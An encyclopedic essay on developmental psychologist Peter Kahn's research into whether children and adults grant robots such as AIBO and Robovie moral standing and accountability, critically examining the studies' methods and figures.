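# Peter H. Kahn Jr. on the moral standing people grant to robots

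## From moral development to robot dogs, 1988–2009

Peter H. Kahn Jr. is a developmental psychologist at the University of Washington who studies how people relate to nature and to machines that imitate living things. Since the early 2000s, he and his colleagues have asked children and adults about robots, first a robot dog and later a humanoid robot that talks, plays games and objects when someone mistreats it. Some questions concern the robot's mind, such as whether it can feel happy. Others are moral, such as whether it is wrong to hit the robot or throw it away, and whether the robot deserves blame if it treats someone unfairly.

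Kahn studies whether people grant robots moral standing or moral accountability. An entity has *moral standing* if people owe it moral consideration for its own sake. Healthy adults have it, telephone poles do not, and animals are usually thought to have some. An entity has *moral accountability* if it can be blamed for harm it has caused. A baby has standing but not accountability, because hurting the baby is wrong but nobody blames the baby for breaking a vase. Kahn has also written on the separate question of whether robots in fact have either.

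### The interview and the strict moral judgment

Kahn studied at the University of California, Berkeley, where, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, he earned a bachelor's degree in English in 1981, a master's in education in 1984 and a doctorate in educational psychology in 1988. His approach comes from the work of Elliot Turiel, a Berkeley psychologist who holds that children distinguish morality from convention. Lawrence Kohlberg, the dominant figure in the field before Turiel, had thought people make this distinction only in adolescence, if ever. Turiel and others found it in much younger children, and in *What is a human?* (2007), Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues counted over 100 published studies that support it.

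Researchers in this tradition rely on the structural-developmental interview, a semi-structured conversation in which the interviewer records a person's judgment and then probes the reasons for it. Suppose an interviewer tells a seven-year-old that Tom tore up a drawing Mia had spent all morning on, and the child says that this was not all right. The child has made a prescription, a judgment about how people ought to act, but children also say that it is not all right to eat soup with your fingers. To separate moral judgments from judgments about custom, the interviewer asks whether the act would be all right in a country where it is customary. Most children then accept eating soup with your fingers, but a child who is thinking morally still objects to tearing up the drawing. The interviewer then asks why, and the child might answer that Mia worked hard on the picture and would be sad. If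 the child had said only that Tom would get into trouble, the judgment would not have counted as moral, because the reason would have been about Tom's interests.

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) sets out the same three conditions for a strict moral judgment: it is prescriptive, it extends to people with different cultural practices, and it rests on justice, fairness or harm. Most of the early evidence about robots does not meet this demanding standard.

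Kahn used interviews of this kind to study how children reason about trust and obligation, and then about nature. In one of the nature studies, a child argued that bears and fish "want to live freely", as people do, and that fish do not like living in polluted water. The child did not mention the animals' usefulness. Kahn collected such answers in *The Human Relationship with Nature* (1999) and took them as evidence that children sometimes value animals for their own sake. He later looked for the same kind of answer in his studies of robots.

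Kahn pursues both interests in the laboratory he directs at Washington, Human Interaction with Nature and Technological Systems. According to *Peter Kahn*, a profile from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the laboratory studies two trends, the degradation of the natural world and the rapid growth of technology. Kahn also edits the journal *Ecopsychology*, as Mesa Refuge's *Peter Kahn* notes.

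### Why a computer cannot take the blame

Before Kahn studied people's beliefs about robots, he argued for a view about the machines themselves in "Human Agency and Responsible Computing" (1992), written with Batya Friedman, who then taught computer science at Colby College. Weckert reprinted the article in *Computer Ethics* (2007). Kahn and Friedman opened with a system that monitors patients in intensive care and adjusts their drugs without waiting for a nurse. They asked whether the system itself could be even partly responsible if it gave the wrong drug.

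Friedman and Kahn approached the question with an example in which a falling boulder kills a hiker. In one version, the boulder fell because the ground had settled. In the other, someone who wanted the hiker dead pushed it, knowing what it would do. Although the boulder and the death are the same in both versions, only the person who pushed is responsible, because that person acted intentionally. Friedman and Kahn concluded that responsibility requires intentionality, by which they meant the capacity for beliefs, desires, understanding, intentions and will. This left the question of whether a computer could have that capacity.

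John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had claimed that even a thermostat has beliefs about whether a room is too hot. Friedman and Kahn saw two ways to put people and machines on the same level. One is to lower people by treating human beliefs and intentions as by-products that never cause anything. They admitted that nobody can conclusively refute this view, just as you can't prove that you are not a brain in a vat. But they argued that we have no positive reason to believe it, and that anyone who did would have to give up the difference between an accident and an intended harm. The other way is to raise machines by supposing that they have mental states like ours. Against this, they relied on an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and matching Chinese symbols by their shapes, using an English rule book.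 The replies may pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer also only manipulates symbols by rule, so it understands nothing either.

From this Friedman and Kahn concluded that people can be morally responsible and that computers, as we can conceive of them today "in material and structure", cannot. They allowed, though, that something other than a brain might one day have a mind. Their conclusion depends mostly on Searle's argument, which drew 26 published commentaries when it first appeared and has always had opponents. A reader who thinks that the right program would understand Chinese can accept the boulder case and still reject the conclusion.

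Friedman and Kahn's advice to designers followed from this view. They warned that some systems weaken users' sense of agency by giving them mechanical roles in a process whose purpose they cannot see. Their example was a programming tutor that interrupted students and forced them back to its own solution, even when the students' solutions might have worked. Other systems seem to be agents with wishes and intentions, which encourages people to shift blame onto the machine. In a simulated failure at a nuclear power plant, operators expected an expert system to "know" about the fault without being told, although they had learned its limits beforehand.

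Both problems can arise in a single system. APACHE was a computer model for deciding when to withdraw life support. Its developers wanted it only to advise, but Friedman and Kahn pointed out that a record of good advice would make it steadily harder for doctors to disagree, until the model was in effect making the decision. They wanted designers to involve future users in the design process and to avoid interfaces that impersonate people. When you drag a file to a trash icon, for example, it is clear that you are the one acting. By this standard, a robot that talks about its hurt feelings is close to the worst possible design. Kahn later built his best-known experiment around such a robot.

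Friedman and Kahn then developed Value Sensitive Design, a method for taking human values such as privacy, autonomy, trust and fairness into account throughout the design of a technology. They described its theory and methods in a 2002 report with the computer scientist Alan Borning. Designers who follow it work out what a value means, study how the people affected understand it, and examine how the technology supports or obstructs it. The studies of robot dogs grew out of this program. Friedman and Kahn had already made a general case for such studies in their 1992 article, where they wrote that philosophy seldom explains how problems of responsibility arise in practice, and that explaining this requires evidence about what people think.

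### What people granted to AIBO

AIBO, Sony's robot dog, cost about $1,500. It could find a ball by itself and kick or head-butt it, and it changed its behavior according to how people treated it. The University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002) described a broad research program on AIBO, including work with Alan Beck and Nancy Edwards of Purdue University on whether a robot could give elderly people some of the benefits of a pet. The findings on moral standing come from studies of owners and of children.

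In *Hardware companions?* (2003), Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analyzed what AIBO owners wrote to one another in online forums. Talk of AIBO as technology was the most common (75%), followed by talk of its mental states (60%), social rapport with it (59%) and its lifelike qualities (49%). Many owners saw no conflict between these views. One called an AIBO a "pal" and part of the family while recalling an initial fascination with the technology. Moral talk was rare. In their 2012 review, Kahn and colleagues put it at 12%, apparently as a share of postings, although they gave the other figures as shares of members.

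Reports of the sample size also differ. The 2003 abstract gives 6,438 postings, and Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*, give the same number, written by 182 adult owners. The 2012 review gives "over 3,000 postings" but describes these as the ones about members' relationships with their AIBO, so they are probably a subset of the 6,438.

The 12% may understate how many owners thought AIBO had moral standing, because they were writing unprompted, and someone who thinks it wrong to kick an AIBO may never have had occasion to write so. But the category included statements that AIBO could be to blame for something, which concern accountability, as well as statements that it had rights, merited respect or could receive care. The recorded share for moral standing alone can therefore only have been the same or lower. Some of the moral postings were heated. When someone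 on a live television program threw an AIBO into the garbage, one member compared it to putting puppies in a bag and burying them. Another, who was often away from home, felt guilty about neglecting the robot and wrote that "he deserves more than that". Owners also seem to have been unusually attached to AIBO. Fink, Mubin and colleagues (2012), in *Anthropomorphic Language in Online Forums about Roomba, AIBO and the iPad*, later found that people used human terms for AIBO significantly more than for a robot vacuum cleaner or a tablet.

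In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues questioned 80 children directly. Half were between 34 and 50 months old and half between 58 and 74 months. Each child had a session of about 45 minutes, part of it with AIBO and part with a stuffed dog named Shanti. As the children played, an interviewer asked whether AIBO was alive, whether it could feel happy or be a friend, and whether it was OK to hit it or to leave it alone for a week. To keep the sessions short, the researchers asked only half of the children the social and moral questions.

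Averaged over the questions, 63% of the preschoolers' answers granted AIBO moral standing, compared with 67% for the stuffed dog. The results were similarly close for mental states (66% for AIBO and 64% for the stuffed dog) and for being alive (25% and 20%). The researchers' counts from the video recordings show that the children behaved quite differently with the two, although their answers alone would suggest that they saw the robot and the plush toy in the same way or were pretending with both.

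| Behavior | With AIBO | With the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at reciprocity (expecting a response) | 683 | 180 |
| Affection | 294 | 310 |
| Exploration | 221 | 150 |
| Apprehension | 143 | 1 |
| Mistreatment | 39 | 184 |
| Animating it by hand or voice | 20 | 207 |

Children flinched when AIBO moved, and put a ball in front of it and told it to kick. They made the stuffed dog hop and thumped it on the floor. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the children distinguished the two, and suggested that AIBO might belong to a new genre for which English has no good words, much as "red or yellow?" is a poor question to ask about an orange. But the children granted moral standing about as often to the stuffed dog they were knocking about as to AIBO, so a preschooler's "not OK" is weak evidence that the child thinks anything is owed to the robot.

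Gail Melson, a developmental psychologist, led a study with Kahn, Friedman and others, *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, in which 72 children aged 7 to 15 met both AIBO and an Australian Shepherd. More of the children saw the living dog as having a physical nature like an animal's. The gap was much smaller for moral standing, which 86% granted to the living dog and 76% to AIBO. The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, reported that the children were no readier to approve of hitting the robot than of hitting the dog, and that older children tended to see the robot as less real.

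The figures for the same robot were 12% in one study and 76% in another. Part of the gap must come from the difference between waiting for a moral remark and asking for one. But Kahn and colleagues themselves pointed to a flaw in the questions. Two of the five moral questions Melson's team asked were whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage, or to destroy it, if you no longer liked it. The team counted "not OK" as a sign of moral standing. Yet most people would also say that it is not OK to throw a working laptop in the garbage, because it cost a lot of money, someone else could use it, and smashing it would be wasteful. None of these reasons is about the laptop's welfare or implies that the laptop has been wronged. Under the strict definition of a moral judgment, "not OK" on its own is only a prescription. It leaves open whether the child would hold to it against custom, and whether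 the reason concerns fairness or harm to AIBO.

In a 2008 study by Stanton, Kahn and others, children with autism played with AIBO and with a mechanical dog that was not a robot. The study adds to the evidence that people respond socially to AIBO but does little to settle the question of its moral standing.

Kahn was wary of the attachments he was recording. In the preschool paper, he and his colleagues compared them to the feelings of someone who cries when a tow truck takes away a car they have owned for decades. They thought this was a derivative kind of caring, which depends on the owner projecting life and personality onto the object. In *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, Kahn called children's relationships with robot pets "partially moral", because children learn from a real animal's needs that their own wishes do not always come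 first.

### What a robot is and what people take it to be

The car comparison makes sense only if there is a fact about the robot that the owner's feelings can miss. Kahn, Freier and colleagues (2004), in *Social and moral relationships with robotic others?*, had already divided the question of whether robots are or could become social from the question of how people respond to them. Three years later *What is a human?*, which Kahn wrote with the Japanese roboticists Hiroshi Ishiguro and Takayuki Kanda among others, turned this into a scheme. An ontological claim is about what the robot is. A psychological claim is about what people take it to be. Kahn and colleagues imagined a future robot that is virtually humanlike and crossed the two kinds of claim:

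| | People take the robot to be human | People do not |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot becomes human** | Case 1: people are right | Case 2: people are wrong |
| **The robot cannot become human** | Case 3: people are wrong | Case 4: people are right |

No survey can show which row of the grid we are in. If every child called a robot human, that would rule out Cases 2 and 4 but would not decide between Cases 1 and 3. Kahn and his co-authors nevertheless thought the psychological question at least as important for how a society functions, since people will act on what they believe. The scheme is about being human, which moral standing does not require (a dog has moral standing), but the same grid works if "has moral standing" replaces "is human".

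They then proposed nine psychological benchmarks for judging how humanlike a robot has become in people's dealings with it. Each benchmark is a basic category of human life, stated abstractly but open to testing. The nine are imitation, creativity, autonomy, privacy, conventionality, reciprocity, moral accountability, intrinsic moral value and authenticity of relation. All of them concern people's responses, so the creativity benchmark is whether people will treat a robot as a partner in making something, not whether the robot is creative. Nathan Freier, one of the co-authors, had already studied conventionality. Children in his study watched an experimenter break the rules of tic-tac-toe by drawing triangles in a game against a software character, then call the character names. The children distinguished the breach of the rules from the moral offense.

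Kahn returned to moral accountability, which he had written about in 1992. The question was whether people would blame a robot itself if, for example, it gave some children in a daycare center more treats than others. Blame involves more than restraint or punishment. People may hunt down a mountain lion that has killed a hiker to protect others, but most do not hold it morally accountable, as they would a human killer. A little evidence about machines already existed from 1995, when Friedman and a colleague, Millett, interviewed computer science undergraduates about cases such as a computer that gives a cancer patient too much radiation. Of these students, 21% consistently held the computer morally responsible. Kahn and colleagues expected the share to be larger for humanlike robots, because the students knew computers well and the machines in the stories hardly resembled people. If the 1992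 argument is sound, all such blame is misplaced, and a larger share would mean more people were making that mistake.

Authenticity of relation is the most ambitious of the nine and the hardest to test. Engineers usually speak of people "using" a computer, but saying that someone is using a friend is a criticism. The paper draws on the philosopher Martin Buber to describe a different way of relating. In what Buber called an I-It relationship, one person treats another as a thing to be analyzed and used. In an I-You relationship, a person meets another with their whole being, without reducing them to a set of concepts. Buber thought that partial forms of this were possible with animals, which stand at the "threshold of mutuality", and even with plants, which stand a step before it. Kahn and colleagues found it unclear whether he would have placed robots at either point, because he also held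 that technologies that increase our power to use the world generally weaken our power to relate to it. They conceded that an I-You relationship is difficult to assess even between two people, and they offered no measure of it for robots.

Intrinsic moral value comes closest to moral standing as defined above, and it is where they had the most to say about method. They saw the same problem that undermines the garbage question. Someone asked whether it is all right to hit a humanoid with a baseball bat may say no for reasons that are about people, such as that the owner would be angry, that the robot is expensive, or that violence is bad for the person who commits it.

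One way around this is to set the robot's claims against a person's own wishes. In the paper's example, a man named Daniel lives with a humanoid. After a burglary, it tells him that it is frightened and asks him to stay home with it in the evenings for two weeks. Researchers could compare how many evenings people would give up for the robot and for a human housemate. Such a sacrifice is hard to explain by the robot's price. But nobody had run the experiment, and the comparison is not conclusive, because Daniel might stay out of his own attachment to the robot.

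Another way is to ask children about aliens who come to an Earth without humans and mistreat what they find there. Rachel Severson and Kahn had tried this with animals and trees, and children granted nature intrinsic value significantly more often than in earlier studies. By 2007 the group had begun to adapt the questions to Robovie, a humanoid robot that Kanda and Ishiguro had developed at ATR. One question was whether it would be all right for the aliens to shut the robot in a closet for a few years.

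## The closet study: children and Robovie, 2008–2012

In his best-known experiment, Kahn let children get to know Robovie and then had a researcher mistreat the robot in front of them. He worked with Robovie's developers, Kanda and Ishiguro, who co-wrote the papers. Robovie rolls on wheels and has two arms, a movable head with camera eyes, and touch sensors. It had already led groups of schoolchildren around the Osaka Science Museum by itself. A child who has just met a machine may have no view about what people owe it, so the researchers first allowed 15 minutes for each child to come to see Robovie as a social partner.

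### Interaction patterns and a hidden operator

They built the session from *interaction patterns*, which the group had presented at a robotics conference in 2008. An interaction pattern is a recurring unit of social exchange, described abstractly enough to fit many cases. When two people meet, for example, they may shake hands or bow, then exchange names and chat. The details vary, but anyone can recognize an introduction, and it makes further conversation easier. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2010), in *Coding Manual for the "Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!" Study*, counted roughly two dozen patterns in the session, while the main paper, from 2012, reports nine.

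Robovie can act by itself, but in this study a hidden person at a computer controlled what it said and did, a technique called the Wizard of Oz method. Kahn and colleagues used it because it allowed conversations that Robovie could not have managed alone and gave every child nearly the same session. Near the end of the interview that followed, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that a person nearby was controlling Robovie, and 81% of the children disagreed with that child. Most of the children were therefore judging a robot that seemed to them to converse, argue and object by itself.

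Ninety children took part, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, with equal numbers of boys and girls. The researchers recruited them through a University of Washington subject pool and gave each a $20 gift certificate. Of the 86 who stated their race or ethnicity, 73 were White. Each child went through the same sequence:

| Interaction pattern | What Robovie did | What the children did |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Greeted the child and offered to shake hands | 97% shook hands |
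| Directing the child's activity | Asked the child to point to a coral in an aquarium | 100% pointed |
| Walking together and sharing history | Talked about Japan and its worries about the Pacific | 64% walked beside it |
| Request for help | Asked the child to move a ball out of its way | 100% moved the ball |
| Awkward pause | Stayed silent when first alone with the child | 83% kept looking at it for several seconds |
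| Recovery from a mistake | Praised the child's "orange" shoes, which were another color | 42% corrected it |
| Taking turns | Played the guessing game I Spy | 100% answered its clues |
| Physical intimacy | Asked for a hug | 94% hugged it |
| Claim of unfair treatment | Objected to going into a closet | 58% looked at the first experimenter |

Before the closet scene, the researchers also let Robovie win an argument with the experimenter in front of the child. Robovie told the child that the corals came from farms in the South Pacific. The experimenter insisted that they came from Seattle, then remembered that Robovie was right.

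Many children treated Robovie with some tact. Of those who did not correct Robovie's mistake about their shoes, 37% later said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. One did not want to "embarrass him". Only 8% thought correcting a robot would have been pointless.

### The closet

During the second round of I Spy, while Robovie was guessing, another experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because "we aren't in need of you anymore." Robovie said this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and none of this mattered to it. Robovie said it did matter and the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said it was scared of being alone in the dark and asked not to be put in the closet.

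The script in the coding manual is harsher. The experimenter complains of being tired of Robovie disagreeing, orders it into the closet and pushes it, and Robovie makes its last plea to the child. The tone matters because a child might object more to an adult's rudeness than to the closet itself.

At most 4% of the children said anything to Robovie during the scene. A few spoke up to the adults, including one who told the second experimenter, "He's not just a robot." The others' silence is weak evidence that they didn't care, since children rarely contradict an adult they have just met.

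The first experimenter then interviewed each child for about 50 minutes. These are the main answers, in percentages:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
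| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| Robovie should be paid for teaching | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Aliens may not crush Robovie | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

Far more children said that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend than said that it should not be owned. Kahn and colleagues took the low figures for freedom from ownership, voting rights and pay as evidence that its moral standing was limited. But most people think that a person can own and sell a dog and still wrong it by shutting it in a closet, and babies have moral standing even though they cannot vote. The wording was also loose, because a child asked whether a person "can" own Robovie might say yes just because someone obviously did.

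The interviewer obtained the 88%, which looks like the strongest moral result, by repeating Robovie's complaint and asking whether the child agreed. When the interviewer asked directly whether it was all right to have stopped Robovie's turn, fewer children (73%) said no. One child in the coding manual explained that the interruption was all right because the interview had to start, but that it was still unfair that it fell on the robot's turn. Children who thought the game ended unfairly may therefore not have thought that anyone did wrong.

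The children were more evenly divided on whether Robovie was alive. 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose, including one who called it "half living, half not". Kahn later drew on such answers for his hypothesis that social robots form a new ontological category.

### How 54% becomes 31%

Suppose that a nine-year-old named Leo is among the 54% of children who said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet. When the interviewer asks why, he says that Robovie was scared, which is a reason about its welfare. The interviewer then asks him to imagine that people in New Guinea put robots in closets all the time. If Leo says that this would be all right because the robots there are used to it, his judgment depends on custom, and he fails the strict test. He would also fail if he condemned the custom but his only reason was that he had wanted to see whether Robovie could guess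 his object, because that reason is about his own fun. Only 31% of the children met all three conditions for a strict moral judgment.

The same test excludes some children who surely believe that people have moral standing. Nearly all the children (98%) said it would not be all right to put a person in the closet, but only 74% met all three conditions. About a quarter of the children who condemned the act therefore failed the test when the victim was human, compared with about two-fifths when it was Robovie. This suggests that 31% is too low an estimate of how many thought Robovie had been wronged, and 54% may be too high, since it includes children like the one who cared only about the game. Every child said it would be all right to put a broom in the closet, so they did not treat Robovie as an ordinary household object.

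The comparison with a person is not quite even, because the children had watched Robovie go into the closet and heard it plead, but only imagined the person. Their reasons also echoed Robovie's scripted protest. They cited welfare about as often for Robovie (50%) as for the person (55%), but they cited fairness much more often for Robovie (35% against 10%), which had complained of unfairness minutes earlier.

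The main weakness of the design is that no group of children saw Robovie go into the closet quietly. The researchers gave it lines that made the two kinds of moral claim that count in the test, about fairness and psychological harm. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether children would protect a robot that made no claim to feelings, or how far the 60% who said Robovie had feelings were believing what it had told them.

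### The alien questions

To rule out reasons about the robot's owner or its price, the interviewer also used the story of aliens on an Earth without people. In this version, the aliens find Robovie. Most children said it was not all right for the aliens to store it in a warehouse for a few years (72%), make it their maid (72%), sell it to other aliens (63%) or crush it for recycling (79%).

These percentages are higher than the 54% for the real closet, although the acts are also worse. The gap is larger for selling, where 63% objected when aliens sold Robovie but only 11% said that a person could not sell it. This gap probably comes partly from the change of wording from "can" to "all right" and partly from the aliens themselves. One child quoted in the coding manual objected that the aliens did not really own Robovie. Another thought that Robovie had been there first and should be the boss.

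An empty Earth also doesn't remove every reason about people. One child argued against crushing Robovie because it might be the only thing left of our civilization, a reason that would also apply to a museum piece. Another would have allowed the crushing if there were other robots like it. The interviewers asked for reasons after each alien question, but the published percentages count every "not all right" whatever the reason. The percentages therefore have the same flaw as the earlier question about throwing AIBO in the garbage. The story does rule out the owner's anger and the price of a replacement as reasons, but a "not all right" answer does not by itself show that a child thinks anything is owed to Robovie.

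### The 15-year-olds

The researchers combined 14 moral answers into a scale, giving one point for each answer that clearly favored Robovie. The 9- and 12-year-olds together averaged 8.59, and the 15-year-olds 5.60. The older children also disagreed more among themselves. A statistical method that groups people with similar answers sorted the 90 children into four clusters:

| Cluster | Mental scale (of 4) | Social scale (of 6) | Moral scale (of 14) | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
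|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on all three | 3.90 | 5.45 | 11.43 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| High mental and social, moderate moral | 3.39 | 5.25 | 7.55 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Low to moderate on all three | 1.04 | 2.76 | 2.32 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| High moral only | 1.63 | 2.88 | 10.31 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Kahn and colleagues warned against concluding that children simply grow out of mistaken ideas about robots. They wrote that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as "a mental, social, and partly moral other." The cluster counts do not support that claim. Sixteen of the 30 were outside the low-scoring cluster, just over half, but four of those 16 were in the cluster that scored high only on the moral scale. The other 12, or 40% of the age group, saw Robovie as mental, social and at least partly moral.

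Most 15-year-olds said that Robovie could be a friend (60%) and that aliens should not crush it (57%), but only 43% said that it had feelings and 37% that putting it in the closet was wrong. A fairer summary is that many 15-year-olds granted Robovie something, and a minority granted it all three.

The eight children who scored high only on the moral scale are puzzling, since people usually think that hurting something is wrong because it can be hurt. These children may have had other reasons, such as a dislike of destruction. Or the appearance of feelings may have been enough for them, as it was for one child in the coding manual, who said that Robovie did not really have feelings but seemed to, and seemed like a person, so we should not force it into a closet.

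The study had no adults, so it is unclear whether the decline continues after 15. Kahn and colleagues suggested that adolescents might be the most skeptical age group. Heather Gary, a doctoral student of Kahn's, later studied adults' views of a humanoid robot in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (2014).

### Whether the children were pretending

Herbert Clark, a Stanford psychologist who studies how people use language, offered a different explanation of why people talk to robots. In a keynote address, *Talking as if*, Clark (2008) proposed that people could treat humanoid robots as characters, meaning moving depictions of people. People already respond to characters in plays, and can pity King Lear without believing that anyone on stage has lost a kingdom. If children respond to Robovie in this way, a child who says "it was not all right" may be judging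 events within the story and may believe that nobody was actually harmed.

Kahn and colleagues gave three replies. The first was that the children had mostly kept to their views for over an hour, even when the interviewer pressed them to explain. The second was that the children acted toward Robovie in ways that matched what they said about it. Neither is a strong objection to Clark, because people can stay absorbed in a play for hours, and someone who is playing along will both act and speak in character.

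The third reply relied on an experiment from Severson's 2010 dissertation. She showed children aged 7 and 10 a robot dinosaur named Pleo and compared their views of it with their views of a dog, a stuffed animal, a tree and a computer. When a child said that Pleo or one of the others had some quality, such as being able to feel a touch, she asked whether that was only pretend. Children said they were pretending about things like the stuffed dog, but those who granted Pleo social and moral qualities said they were not.

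This is much better evidence, since it shows that children can report pretense when they are aware of it. But the question about touch is weak. Pleo has touch sensors all over its body (KNKX, 2013), so a child could say without pretending that it feels a touch and mean only that it detects one. Pleo also moves like an animal and does not plead in English, so the result may not carry over to Robovie.

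Severson was more cautious in the same year. In *Behaving as or behaving as if*, Severson and Carlson (2010) said that researchers had yet to establish whether children were pretending with robots. They saw reason to doubt that children were, because a robot comes with a personality that the child did not invent, whereas a child playing with a doll decides what the doll is like.

Severson later tested this idea with 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9, who played with Pleo and with a stuffed puppet. Barker, Severson and Lindner (2018), in *Children's Understanding of Robots*, reported that the children made the puppet move or talk for 39% of their time with it, but made Pleo do so for only 7% of their time with it. They spent 23% of their time with Pleo in back-and-forth play. The difference in moral standing was less clear, because the children granted more of it to Pleo but still a fairly high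 level to the puppet, much as the preschoolers had done with AIBO and the stuffed dog.

Clark's theory can also accommodate the difference in play. A robot performs its own part, as an actor does, so people can follow the performance without moving its arms. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) developed the theory and applied it to the closet study. They argued that "Robovie" can refer to the machine or to the character it depicts. The 60% of children who said that Robovie had feelings could have meant the character, and the 89% who did not rule out selling it could have meant the machine. On this reading, the children who would not call it living or nonliving could not settle on one of the two meanings.

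The answers are consistent with this reading but do not require it. People buy and sell dogs without doubting that dogs have feelings, so a child could give both answers about the same thing. *The second-order problem of other minds* (2023), a published response, suggested that people may see robots as real social agents with fewer capacities and moral rights than humans. This would also explain why the children thought Robovie deserved its turn in the game but not a wage.

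Kahn and colleagues conceded that one kind of pretense would be very hard to detect. They imagined a minister who preaches God's love every Sunday for years while privately doubting it. Everything the minister says and does fits the belief. People might talk about robots in the same way, although the researchers doubted this would happen often. One way to look for such pretense is to ask people to make sacrifices for a robot, as in the earlier example of Daniel, who must give up his evenings to stay home with a frightened robot. No child in the closet study had to give up anything for Robovie.

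## Blame, secrets and a new category of being, 2010–2017

After the closet study, in which Robovie was the victim, Kahn's group tested whether people would hold a robot accountable for harming them. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), Robovie wrongly denied a $20 prize to each of 40 undergraduates, and an experimenter then asked the students about the robot and its mistake.

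### The scavenger hunt

As before, a hidden operator controlled Robovie, and the researchers built the 15-minute session from interaction patterns. For most of the session, Robovie was friendly. It shook hands, explained the history of bonsai, complimented each student's shoes and joked that it would wear the same ones if it had feet. The experimenter then introduced a game in which the student picked a card listing 20 items and had two minutes to find at least seven of them nearby, while Robovie kept count. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to win. But when time ran out, while the experimenter was out of the room, Robovie said the student had found only five.

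In the script in Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013), *Coding Manual for the Study*, Robovie told students who objected that it never made mistakes like that and that they had seemed nervous. If a student pointed to the items crossed off on the card, Robovie answered that the student must be mistaken. Co-author Heather Gary said in a University of Washington news release that most students argued with the robot and some accused it of lying or cheating.

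In the 50-minute interview, each of the 40 students rated how accountable Robovie was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely). They also rated a person who had done the same thing and a vending machine that had failed to give change. Sixty-five percent of the students held Robovie accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than the person and more accountable than the vending machine, and both differences were statistically significant.

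The 65% is 26 students, and with a sample of this size the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 78%. The 65% also includes students who thought Robovie was only slightly accountable. The students may not all have understood "accountable" the same way. The interviewers used an example to explain how accountability differs from responsibility, but the manual has separate codes for students who heard the example at the start, at the end or not at all.

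A more serious problem is that Robovie had already told many of the students that it was responsible. When they kept objecting, it said, "I am responsible for making this judgment," and if they asked for the experimenter, it said there was no need because the decision was its own. As in the closet study, the researchers scripted the robot to make the claim they were testing. A student who agreed may only have been describing the job that the experimenter had given Robovie. One said, "He's accountable because that's his job." That is a reason to take a complaint about the score to Robovie, but it doesn't imply that Robovie deserves blame.

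The students' other answers don't settle the matter. Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that about three-quarters said Robovie could be forgiven, which seems to presuppose that it could do wrong. But one student in the manual compared this to forgiving a dog that has tracked mud through the house, because "he's just a dog." That is closer to excusing the dog, since it means the dog was never a proper target for blame.

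Half of the students called Robovie conscious, but only about 30% thought it had emotions. Since 65% gave it some accountability, at least a third must have held it accountable without thinking it had emotions.

Kahn and colleagues applied the result to war. In a passage quoted by Time, they suggested that when robots kill civilians by accident, most people may hold the robot itself partly accountable. They wanted the laws of armed conflict to take account of this, along with the chain of command that controls the robots. Kahn also told the university that robotic warfare in general worried him because it distances people from war and can make war more likely.

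The study only weakly supports even the prediction about public opinion. The students had chatted with Robovie before it cost them $20, whereas most people who judge a military robot will never have met it. And even if the prediction is right, that doesn't show that the law should treat robots as accountable. Anyone who accepts the 1992 argument that computers cannot be responsible would draw nearly the opposite lesson, that the law should prevent commanders and manufacturers from escaping blame when the public is angry at a robot. Kneer, a philosopher at the University of Zürich, has raised the same concern about owners, users and designers.

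### Whether people blame robots at all

*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) seems at first to contradict the 2012 result. In the experiment, a small humanoid robot named Nao told people about a runaway train in a coal mine that was going to kill four miners. The robot could have switched the train to a side track, where it would have killed one, but had chosen not to. In one version, the robot added that it felt guilty and ashamed. Lee and colleagues ran the experiment online with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch participants, and then in a Dutch laboratory with 106 people who met the robot in person. Participants rated how much blame and punishment the robot deserved, from 1 to 7. Lee and colleagues concluded that people online would punish the robot but not blame it, and that people in the laboratory would do neither.

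Their figures do not support this conclusion. Online participants gave the robot more blame for the deaths than punishment, with averages of 3.13 and 2.64 among the Americans and 2.59 and 2.18 among the Dutch. Lee and colleagues based their conclusion on a different analysis, which tested whether people who saw more capacity for thought or feeling in the robot also gave it more blame or punishment. They found some connection for punishment but not for blame online, and none for either in the laboratory.

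That analysis shows what blame depends on, but it does not measure how much people blamed the robot. It would have found no connection even if everyone in the laboratory had given the robot a 5 for blame, however much feeling they saw in it. Lee and colleagues do not report average blame or punishment for the laboratory. But they found that people whose anger and disgust had risen during the session blamed the robot more, so at least some people must have given it more than the minimum.

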